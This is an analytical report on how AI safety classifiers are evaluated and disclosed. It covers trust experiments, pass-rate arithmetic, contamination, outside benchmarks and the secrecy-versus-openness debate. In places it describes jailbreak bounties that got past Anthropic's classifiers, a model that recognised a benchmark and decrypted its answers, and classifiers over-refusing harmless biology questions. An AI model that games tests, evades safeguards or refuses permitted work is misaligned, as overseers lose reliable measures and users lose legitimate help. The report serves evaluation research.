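Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, note that researchers have shown the benefit of natural frequencies in medicine, law and education, but that earlier work covered only cases with a single yes-or-no sign and two possible explanations for it. A simple classifier fits that description, since it either blocks a request or doesn't, and the request is either harmful or harmless. It's less clear that the earlier results apply to a system with two stages, or one where each customer sets the threshold.

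Participants in these studies had to do the arithmetic themselves, but a developer can do it for a classifier's users by publishing a statement such as "about 2 in every 100 requests we block are harmful." The developer needs an estimate of precision on real traffic to do this.

### Does a stated accuracy change what people do?

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) reported that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance helps its users, or which users it helps. Several experiments have tested parts of that question by giving participants an AI system's suggestions for a task, which they were free to ignore. Users can't ignore a safety classifier's block, so these experiments are better evidence of how people interpret accuracy figures than of how they would respond to a classifier.

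Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

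The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. These statements were true, because the team had built four models with those accuracies. But all four made identical predictions on the 40 dates, so the groups differed only in what they had read.

In the first half of the experiment, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60%, 70% or no accuracy figure. They mostly treated 90% and 95% alike, although a model with 95% accuracy makes half as many mistakes. After 20 dates, each participant saw a screen with their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how readily people switched to the model's answer before they saw the screen, and 1.4%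 afterwards. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

Yin and colleagues then varied how well the model performed in the first half. In an experiment with 757 people, some saw a model get only 55% of the first 20 dates right. After that, those who had read a stated accuracy of 60% followed it about as often as those who had read 90%. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and the difference still mattered after participants had seen poor results. The model's observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated figure was.

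People notice a published figure, and it can change their behaviour even when the system behaves no differently, but this doesn't mean they understand it. A developer that published a flattering pass rate would gain unearned trust, at least until users saw how the classifier performed.

Users of a safety classifier can't easily observe its accuracy. Participants in the experiment saw the model's score on a screen, but a classifier's users see only their own blocks. A programmer can count hers and judge which were mistakes, which gives her a rough check on the false positive rate. She can't check recall, because the harmful requests that get through are in other people's conversations. If a developer overstated the classifier's recall, users couldn't discover this from their own experience.

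### When the figure makes no difference

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested whether people ignore accuracy figures because they don't understand them. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first on their own and then again after seeing a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with a comparison, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast.

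The 75% figure had no significant effect on how much people relied on the system. The comparisons didn't increase reliance either, and people who read one made worse decisions, getting 48% of the loans right, compared with 55% in the group that saw only the figure and 54% in the group that saw neither. Some participants didn't know or trust what the system was compared to, such as French trains. A second study, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, also found that the comparisons weren't enough to make people rely on the system appropriately.

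The system gave the right advice on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. Participants averaged 52%. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got only 43% right. A better explanation of the system's accuracy wouldn't help someone who wrongly believes they can do better alone.

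This null result is compatible with the dating experiment, where stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% also made little difference compared with stating nothing, and 75% is close to that range. He and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one.

Neither experiment tested the kind of figure that safety classifier developers like to publish, which is usually well above 90%. At that level, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can matter. A classifier that allows 99.9% of harmless requests makes a fifth as many mistakes on them as one that allows 99.5%. If people barely distinguish 90% from 95%, they are unlikely to notice that difference. "One wrong block in every 1,000 harmless requests" and "one in every 200" would probably be easier to tell apart, although the experiments didn't test that wording.

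### The type of error matters more than the total

An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a system makes, and people care a good deal about this. For *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlighted sentences containing meeting requests, and deliberately made it right only half the time. Over 20 emails, one version made eight false positives and two misses, and the other made two false positives and eight misses.

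Participants who used the version with more false positives thought it was more accurate, by about 13 percentage points, and were more willing to use it than those who used the other version. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Their explanation is that a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, while after a missed request users have to read the email carefully and schedule the meeting by hand.

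A safety classifier's false positives stop a user's work or give her a weaker model's answer, while its misses usually don't affect her because someone else sent the harmful request. Users will therefore tend to judge a classifier by its false positives. If a developer publishes only an overall pass rate, they can't compare it with their own experience.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested ways to prepare people for the assistant's mistakes. They recruited 150 people for this part and kept the 116 who passed an attention check. Some saw a dial showing that the assistant was 50% accurate. The dial lowered the accuracy they expected by roughly 12 percentage points compared with people who hadn't seen it, but their average estimate was still above 50%.

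Other participants saw four example sentences, with the assistant's decision on each and the words that influenced it highlighted in blue. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to publishing example requests. People who saw the examples rated their understanding of the assistant at 5.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.4 for those who didn't. But the researchers didn't ask them to predict how the assistant would treat a new sentence, so the examples may have made people more confident without making them better at predicting.

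A second study had 325 people after similar exclusions. Preparing people made them more willing to accept the version with more misses, which they otherwise liked less, but made no difference for the other version. Preparation had no significant effect on how quickly or accurately they handled their email. In the version with more misses, a slider for adjusting the detection threshold clearly raised acceptance, the accuracy dial did so weakly, and the examples had no significant effect. Each group in these comparisons had only about 20 people, too few to rank the methods. Acceptance is also something developers want from users, and it doesn't show understanding, since a biologist can accept a classifier's errors without being able to predict any of them.

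### Telling people where a system fails

Rates by category should help users more than an average, because users can see when to be careful. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), with 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with warnings about where the AI was weak.

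Everyone who saw the AI's answers read that it was 90% accurate. Each person labelled 30 items. The AI correctly labelled 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the other ten, which came from two groups it handled badly. In the bird task, for instance, the groups were two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who got warnings saw a sentence beside each of those ten items, for example that the AI was 20% accurate on that type.

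On the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone. The AI without warnings didn't produce a significant improvement on any task. But the group with warnings and the group with the AI alone didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the warnings themselves raised overall accuracy. With about 25 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. On satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference.

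The woodpecker results are the clearest evidence that warnings can help. On woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse than people working alone, because they trusted an AI that was usually wrong. People who got the warning avoided this.

In the review task, by contrast, the warnings didn't help on the items they described. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. Participants apparently didn't realize this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it. The warnings also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

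A safety classifier's user would also have difficulty acting on an error rate alone. Knowing that the classifier wrongly blocks 10% of harmless virology questions helps her if she can apply for vetted access, use another model or report the block. Without such options, she knows that the tool is unreliable but still can't do her work.

The warnings in this experiment also appeared beside the relevant item, while the user was making the decision. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 are in charts in a long technical document, which few users will have in mind when a request fails. A block notice that included the category's error rate would be much closer to what Cabrera and colleagues tested.

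### Explaining individual decisions

Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that explaining a decision may also help people learn the rules. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, a site of discussion forums with their own rules and moderators. Explaining why a post was removed was associated with lower odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts. Explanations from automated accounts had about the same association as those written by people, which matters for safety classifiers because no developer could have staff explain every block.

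The study was observational, so other differences between the forums or the users may explain part of the result. It also measured compliance rather than understanding. On Reddit, a user who learns the rules and writes acceptable posts is a success. If a safety classifier's explanations led to fewer blocks, the number of blocks wouldn't show how much of the drop came from users who had learned to ask permitted questions and how much from people who had learned to disguise forbidden ones.

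### Which information helps which user

No published study appears to have given people a safety classifier's test results, taxonomy or test suite and measured what they learned. The closest experiments are about dates, loans, emails, hotel reviews and birds, and the most recent is from 2023. Any advice to developers about what to publish for users therefore relies on analogy with these experiments.

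An overall figure is most useful to people with ordinary needs who want to know whether the classifier is likely to interfere with their requests. A novelist who reads that it wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000 knows roughly what she needs to know. The developer should say whether the figure counts requests or sessions and whether it includes correct blocks. The developer should also report the false positive rate separately from recall, since users experience the two differently.

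Biologists, security researchers and others who work near a blocked subject need accuracy rates by category. An overall figure can be worse for them than no figure, because people tend to trust a system more when they read a high number, and that number may apply to almost all users but not to them.

Examples with expected classifications should help most when a user wants to know whether a particular block was an error or the developer's policy, which a published rate can't show. But the evidence for examples is the weakest, because the email experiment measured only participants' feeling of understanding.

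A list of expected classifications shows how the developer wants the classifier to label each example, whereas the email assistant's examples showed its actual decisions, including one sentence that it arguably got wrong. A user who sees only the list may assume that the classifier's results always match it. Publishing the pass rate beside each group of examples would correct that impression.

A developer could test all this fairly easily. It could give one group of biologists the overall rate, another the rates by category and a third some worked examples, then ask everyone to predict which of 40 new requests the classifier would block. Comparing their predictions with the classifier's real decisions would show which information helped. The dating experiment paid most participants only a few dollars each. Biologists would cost more, but a company that can train Fable 5 can afford them.

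## Does a published pass rate describe how the classifier performs in use?

A pass rate describes one set of requests marked under one set of rules, so even someone who reads it correctly may not be able to predict what the classifier will do. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading safety tests the way scientists read experiments, by asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. A result can be valid without supporting the broader claim that people draw from it.

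### One classifier, three pass rates

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 requests, sorted into four categories like those Anthropic uses for cybersecurity. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| Category | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 300 | 297 | 3 |
| High-risk dual use | 200 | 194 | 6 |
| Low-risk dual use | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Benign | 300 | 24 | 276 |

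The classifier should block the prohibited and high-risk requests and allow the benign ones, and it does so for 767 of those 800. Anthropic's policy doesn't settle whether the 200 low-risk requests should be blocked or allowed, so the pass rate depends on how the developer classifies them. If the developer expects the classifier to allow them, 80 more decisions count as passes and the pass rate is 84.7%. If the developer expects it to block them, 120 more count and the pass rate is 88.7%. If the developer leaves them out, the pass rate is 767 out of 800, or 95.9%.

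All three figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which rule produced it. The rule can also determine which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a second classifier makes the same decisions as the first, except that it blocks only 40 of the low-risk requests.

| Treatment of low-risk requests in scoring | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected classification is "allow" | 84.7% | 92.7% |
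| Expected classification is "block" | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Left out | 95.9% | 95.9% |

Someone who scans public websites professionally would much prefer the second classifier, but two of the three scoring methods wouldn't reflect that preference. Readers can therefore learn little from a pass rate without the expected classifications.

Leaving out the low-risk requests raises the pass rate here by 7 to 11 percentage points and removes the category whose treatment users find hardest to predict. The omission is defensible, because nobody can mark a decision right or wrong if the right answer is unclear, and Anthropic's guidance on designing safety tests advises against ambiguous items. But the developer could still report that the classifier blocks 60% of low-risk requests, without calling those blocks passes or failures.

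The 95.9% also depends on the mix of requests. If 99% of them were benign, as they might be in real use, the classifier would get only 91% to 92% right.

A developer also has to choose what counts as one test item. Business Standard reports that when Anthropic tests a model in a simulated conversation, one inappropriate response at any point fails the whole conversation. A classifier scored this way would have a lower pass rate than if each message counted separately.

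### How much a small test can rule out

A classifier that makes no errors in 300 trials may still have an error rate of up to about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 independent trials without an error is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a clean result makes any higher rate unlikely. But a classifier with an error rate of 0.5% would still produce a clean result 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of error-free trials, so a developer needs about 3,000 of them to claim an error rate below 0.1%.

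If the 300 trials were harmless requests and the product receives a million harmless requests a day, "no false positives" is compatible with up to 10,000 wrong blocks a day. That limit also assumes the trials are independent. Three hundred requests made from ten templates, with only a name or a place changed, contain much less information than 300 separately written ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends reporting at least the accuracy and its standard error when each test item has only two possible outcomes. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary between samples of the same size. For a pass rate p on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 92% pass rate on 300 benign requests has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the long-run rate probably lies between 89% and 95%. If the classifier makes no errors, the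 formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, so an upper limit on the error rate is more informative.

Sampling error also affects a comparison Anthropic published in 2025. It reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic said the increase wasn't statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or considerably larger than the one measured.

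Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper on the successor cites the 0.38% as the older system's refusal rate, without that caveat. Anthropic's summary of the paper compares it with the new system's 0.05% and reports an 87% drop. The two figures also measure slightly different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged. The new system may well refuse much less, but the evidence doesn't justify a figure as precise as 87%.

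### Fixed prompts and people who adapt

A larger sample makes a pass rate more precise, but the rate may still not measure what readers want to know. Anthropic tried 10,000 artificial attack prompts on the first Constitutional Classifiers, and 4.4% got through, with a sampling error of only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

The 4.4% success rate is an average over prompts that Anthropic prepared in advance. About 440 of them succeeded, and a real adversary who found one of those would reuse it and drop the others. An adversary who can keep trying cares less about the average than about whether any prompt works and how long it takes to find one.

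Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 came closer to measuring that. The system held out for five days, but by the end of the seventh day four participants had got past it on all eight questions, one of them with a single approach that worked on every question. This is consistent with the 4.4%, because a classifier can stop more than 95% of a fixed set of attacks and still fail within a week against hundreds of people who learn from each attempt.

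The challenge also differed from real use. Participants found out at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real adversary would have to try using it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have updated them. Both conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack, but a real adversary can take longer than a week.

Results for one version don't carry over to another. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a single approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Combining its record against attackers with the later version's low refusal rate would not accurately describe either version.

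For the January 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attempts by human testers. According to Anthropic, the testers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious failure, the lowest rate of any system it had tested. At the rate the company measured for the older design, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four. Even if the successor failed at that older rate, testers would find one failure or none about 12% of the time by chance, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

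No tester found an approach that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the successor. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no such approach exists. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version without finding one. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort. The test result depends on the testers' skill as well as on the classifier.

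The successor's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from real traffic, so it describes ordinary use better than a score on artificial prompts would. But Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system records its decisions without carrying them out. If so, no users saw a block, so none rephrased a question and tried again, or left, because of one. The rate could rise or fall once users see the blocks.

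Developers can also build tests that adapt. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. A developer with such a system could publish how much automated effort it takes to produce a serious failure in each new version. That would describe resistance to attack better than a pass rate on old prompts, although outsiders would have to trust the developer's system.

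Pass rates on fixed tests may still be useful for comparisons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of main models rather than classifiers. Models that focused heavily on how a test would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests underestimated their good behaviour. But models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores still helped to rank them. If the same holds for classifiers, a rise from 90% to 95% on an unchanged test suite is evidence of improvement, even though neither figure describes performance on real traffic.

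A classifier's pass rate doesn't account for requests that never reach it. Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and this gap would not have changed their pass rate. Anthropic later had another model search those conversations, and The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, though more than half of those came from Anthropic's own teams.

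### When the test items are public

Publishing a test suite lets outsiders check a developer's score, but it can also make later scores less reliable. If test items end up in a system's training data, the system may do well on them because it was trained on them. Researchers call this contamination.

Answers to public tests leak easily. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to a test of web research had spread through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Leaked answers could also reach a safety classifier, even though it doesn't search the web, if its developer collects training examples there.

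Contamination can happen without cheating. A developer might collect harmful prompts for training without noticing that they include a public test suite. It might generate more training examples with a language model trained on the test items, producing some that closely resemble those items. Or it might adjust the classifier's threshold until the public test score looks good, so that the threshold suits the test items unusually well although the classifier was never trained on them.

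Suppose a classifier has memorised 40% of a test suite and gets 75% of the other items right. Its pass rate would be 85%, but it would get only 75% of new requests of the same kind right. Publishing the expected classifications makes memorising easier because a developer can train on the items without labelling them. That is one reason to withhold the labels, as AWS does.

A tester can detect this by comparing results on public items with results on hidden items from the same pool, as MLCommons can with its prompts.

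A private test suite can have a similar problem. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial prompts that a model wrote from the company's list of permitted and forbidden content, and tested them partly on artificial prompts too. Even if no prompt appeared in both sets, artificial prompts may resemble each other more than they resemble what people type. Testing on real traffic is a useful check, if someone can label the requests reliably.

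According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends new and varied test data to reduce contamination. A developer that publishes its whole test suite should therefore expect to replace it. Users can still consult the old items to see what the developer meant to block and to recheck past scores, but the items become less useful for measuring the next classifier.

### What outsiders have measured

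Outside tests show how far a classifier's results can differ from what a label such as "safety classifier" suggests. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a 2026 test of six classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has a commercial interest in classifiers that don't interfere with their work. It also wrote the benchmark used in the test.

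LatchBio chose 73 problems from that benchmark. In 33 of them the request was dangerous, sometimes in a way that only an expert would spot, and the other 40 were routine research tasks. Each classifier judged every problem three times, and LatchBio took the majority decision. These are the results for four of the six:

| Classifier | Dangerous problems caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
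| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 had the best overall score, at 58%. A program that allowed everything would have scored 55%, because 40 of the 73 problems were harmless. The OpenAI classifier got 37 problems right, fewer than that program would have. The overall scores also need checking, because LatchBio reports about 28% for Nemotron but the rates in the table imply about 52%.

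Shieldstral returns a score and lets the customer set the threshold, but changing the threshold can't fix scores that are in the wrong order. In LatchBio's test, Shieldstral rated a randomly chosen routine problem as more dangerous than a randomly chosen dangerous one about 59% of the time. The threshold with the highest overall accuracy let everything through.

Some of the correct decisions were accidental. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction to legitimate research 34 times and to dangerous problems only three times. It caught dangerous problems mostly under a category meant for misuse of programming tools, apparently because the requests contained scripts or data files. A pass rate counts these blocks as successes, but they give little reason to expect a block when a dangerous request contains no code. The routine tasks that most classifiers refused were all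 defensive or basic research that mentioned an alarming name, such as Salmonella or malaria.

Llama Guard 4's 76% is based on only 33 dangerous problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 87%. LatchBio also acknowledges that some of the classifiers weren't built for this kind of material. Four of the six applied their own taxonomies, of which only Llama Guard 4's explicitly mentions biological weapons. A developer could reasonably answer that its classifier followed its own taxonomy and that LatchBio judged it by a different one. But a customer who assumed that a safety classifier covers biological weapons would still want to know the results.

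LatchBio tested these classifiers because it could run them separately. An outsider using a commercial AI service can see that a safeguard blocked a request, but not which one. LatchBio had earlier found that services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine questions more often than questions with a hidden danger.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small test of how often Claude Fable 5 blocks harmless questions. The author took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent them through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The paper is anonymous, so readers can't weigh its author's expertise or interests, and its results are at best suggestive.

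| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't describe anyone's ordinary use. It would have been lower with more philosophy and less biology. The author had expected blocks in virology and computer security, which account for 11 of the 43 blocks. The other six subjects had 32 blocks in 90 questions.

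Fable 5 blocked all 15 biology questions, which is strong evidence of a high block rate, since a true rate below about 80% would rarely produce that result. But the author's main finding, that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, depends on a difference of four questions. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten. The computer security result is also weak, because zero blocks in 15 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The author warns that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time. Anthropic has since loosened its biology safeguards considerably.

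The result does fit the much lower science score that Vals AI gave Fable 5 when it counted refusals as failures.

### Why a developer may call the same block a success

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The anonymous author counted that block as a false positive, as almost any user would, but the expected classification under Anthropic's launch policy for biology was "block". The classifier therefore scored 100% on school biology if the test measures whether it follows the policy, and 0% if the test measures whether harmless questions get through.

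A developer's engineers need to know whether the classifier learned the rules they gave it, and they can't find out if the test marks correct applications of a broad rule as errors. If blocks inside the safety margin counted as failures, the easiest way to improve the score would also be to shrink the margin, even if that let more harmful requests through.

Users, however, need to know how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for any reason. A developer could publish both the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of decisions that followed its policy. If the classifier almost always followed the policy but still blocked many harmless requests, the policy would be causing most of those blocks, and better training alone wouldn't prevent them.

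### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

In October 2023, Anthropic wrote that many existing test suites were limited indicators of models' capabilities or safety. It published detailed recommendations on 13 November 2026. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

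The recommendations mostly concern AI models, but many also apply to classifiers. Ryan reports that one of Anthropic's three priorities is for developers to define what they want to measure before they test. In the illustrative test of 1,000 requests, that would have meant choosing the expected classification of low-risk requests before seeing which choice gave the best score.

Anthropic warns that seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, can change a result. The anonymous test of Fable 5 required single-letter replies, so students who ask for an explanation of natural selection might see a different block rate. In separate guidance, Anthropic says that testers should access the model in the way their claim describes, so a test run through a programming tool is weak evidence about a consumer chatbot.

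Longer conversations are harder to test with a fixed suite, because a user can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Business Standard describes Anthropic's solution, in which a second AI model plays the user and responds to what the tested model has just said. A classifier that reads only the latest message could do badly on such a test even if it did very well on separate prompts. But because every conversation develops differently, two developers could no longer compare results on identical items.

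Anthropic argues that a flat refusal is rarely the right response to a sensitive request, and that refusing to engage with someone in crisis is itself a failure. A classifier cannot easily follow this recommendation alone because it can only block a request or let it through, whereas a main model can offer support or answer the harmless part of a question. The classifier may therefore give the expected classification when the person asking gets no useful help. That result would count as a success in the classifier's own pass rate but as a failure in a test of the whole product.

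Anthropic also recommends documenting how a test was set up so that others can reproduce the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. Anthropic's charts for Fable 5.1 don't follow its own recommendation, since outsiders have neither the test requests nor the graders' instructions.

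## When disclosure helps the adversary: formal models and an experiment

If Anthropic published those test requests and instructions, outsiders could use them to check its charts, but adversaries could also study them. Security experts debated this trade-off long before safety classifiers existed. Researchers have since worked out in some detail when secrecy protects a system and when it mostly hinders honest users.

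### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Anyone can look up how RSA, a common encryption method, works, but an eavesdropper can't read a message without the private key, a long number that only the recipient has.

*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. People can easily use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas changing the method is hard. Designers can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but not how much it would take to guess a secret method. A key of 128 random bits, for example, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

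Encryption can stay secure after its design is published because the key is still secret. A safety classifier has no key, so even a well-built one may not stay effective after its taxonomy is published. It learns its boundary from training examples, and an adversary who knows the boundary knows what to avoid. Retraining doesn't replace that boundary the way a new key replaces an old one, because the same requests are still harmful. The threshold is a little like a key in that it is a single number the developer can change quickly, but unlike replacing an encryption key, changing the threshold affects honest users.

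CITP points out that armed forces sometimes have to break Kerckhoffs's rule. A navy can't protect a troopship with encryption, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. A classifier's developer is in a similar position.

Secrecy can be useful even if it isn't enough alone. In a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, the author accepts that secrecy provides some security because it makes an attack take more work. The author, who admits to having helped spread the slogan "no security through obscurity", objects to owners who learn of a flaw and try to keep it quiet indefinitely.

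### Swire's model

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a draft that led to his later model, Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but if he survives, or a friend sees him fall, the next one will walk around it. Hiding a defence therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned.

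People who attack computers can usually try again easily. Swire imagines a program with 12 ways in, 11 of which freeze it permanently. A hacker with one copy would be foolish to try, but a hacker with many copies can lose some and keep trying. The defender can move the traps between attacks so that what attackers learned last time no longer helps. Retraining a classifier has some of this effect.

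Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can go unnoticed even if an intruder walks past it many times. A visible block is like the pit, while monitoring that only flags a conversation for later review is more like the camera. Anthropic made much the same distinction when it defended its invisible safeguard in June 2026. Swire's reasoning supports Anthropic's claim that hidden safeguards are harder to probe, but he also counts accountability among the benefits of openness, and the invisible safeguard had very little of it.

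Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's 2004 article. Swire asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, for example by showing them how to fix a weakness. The answers give four cases, and the last column has examples for safety classifiers.

| Swire's case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example |
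|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | A known flaw in a free classifier that many platforms run |
| Military | High | Low | The NNSA's list of warning signs |
| Information sharing | High | High | A new bypass that works on several companies' classifiers |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The fact that a classifier blocks requests for ransomware |

Supporters of open source assume that disclosure tells attackers little, leads to better defences and spreads those defences to others who need them. Swire argues that secrecy is more useful when any of these assumptions fails. He expects disclosure to help defenders most when a system has many separate users, nobody can inform the friendly ones without also informing hostile ones, and nobody can order users to install a fix. OpenAI's CSAM classifier fits this description better than Fable 5's classifiers, although OpenAI vets the platforms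 that run it and could warn them privately.

The model depends on judging how much attackers learn from each attempt. Commenting on a draft of the article in *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. Shostack also pointed out that attackers need only enough information to get started, and that nobody knows how well they trade it among themselves. Swire replied that if partial information is all an attacker needs, there is less reason for secrecy.

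A developer could rank almost any item as "high" help to attackers, and Swire's model has no numbers that outsiders could use to challenge the ranking. Swire predicts in his draft that companies with monopoly power will hide more than is good for society.

### The price of opacity

Computer scientists have modeled part of the problem mathematically as strategic classification. A firm chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and people change their applications to fit it. For instance, a borrower might open extra credit cards to improve her credit score. People make a change only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort it takes. The firm expects this and sets a stricter rule to allow for it.

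For a safety classifier, the application is a request and the change is a new wording. Honest users reword requests too. A nurse, for example, might explain that her question about an overdose concerns a patient.

Most work on strategic classification assumes that people know the rule used to classify them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a firm hides it. People then try to work out the rule from what they can see, such as which of their friends got loans. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the credit-scoring agency SCHUFA's secret formula.

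Suppose the firm's real rule is f, but people adapt to a rule g that they believe it uses. Write err(f, g) for the share of people the firm then judges wrongly. If the rule is public, people adapt to f itself and the share is err(f, f). Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the difference:

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

If the price is positive, the firm makes fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. If it is negative, secrecy works better.

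### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those at 5 or above deserve acceptance. Anyone can raise their score by up to 1 point, and would do so to get in. (These numbers are invented. A high score is good here, so for a safety classifier it would mean that a request looks safe.)

The firm publishes a threshold of 6. Everyone between 5 and 6 raises their score to 6 and gets in. Nobody below 5 can reach 6, so the firm makes no mistakes.

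Suppose the firm hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 5.5. Those between 5 and 5.5 raise their scores only to 5.5. Those between 5.5 and 6 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The firm rejects all 100 of these deserving applicants, and the price of opacity is 10 percentage points.

A much smaller misunderstanding would do just as much harm. If applicants believed the threshold was 5.99, everyone who needed to raise their score would stop just short, and the firm would still reject the same 100 people. Overestimating the threshold would do less harm. If applicants believed it was 6.5, those between 5.5 and 6 would aim for 6.5 and get in, while the 50 between 5 and 5.5 would give up because they couldn't reach 6.5.

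Anthropic's safety margin has a similar effect to the gap between 5 and 6, because a user who doesn't know how wide the margin is may stop rewording too soon.

### When the price is positive

Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding the rule increases errors whenever the share of people whose results change is more than twice the error rate under the public rule. They call this increase the "price of opacity".

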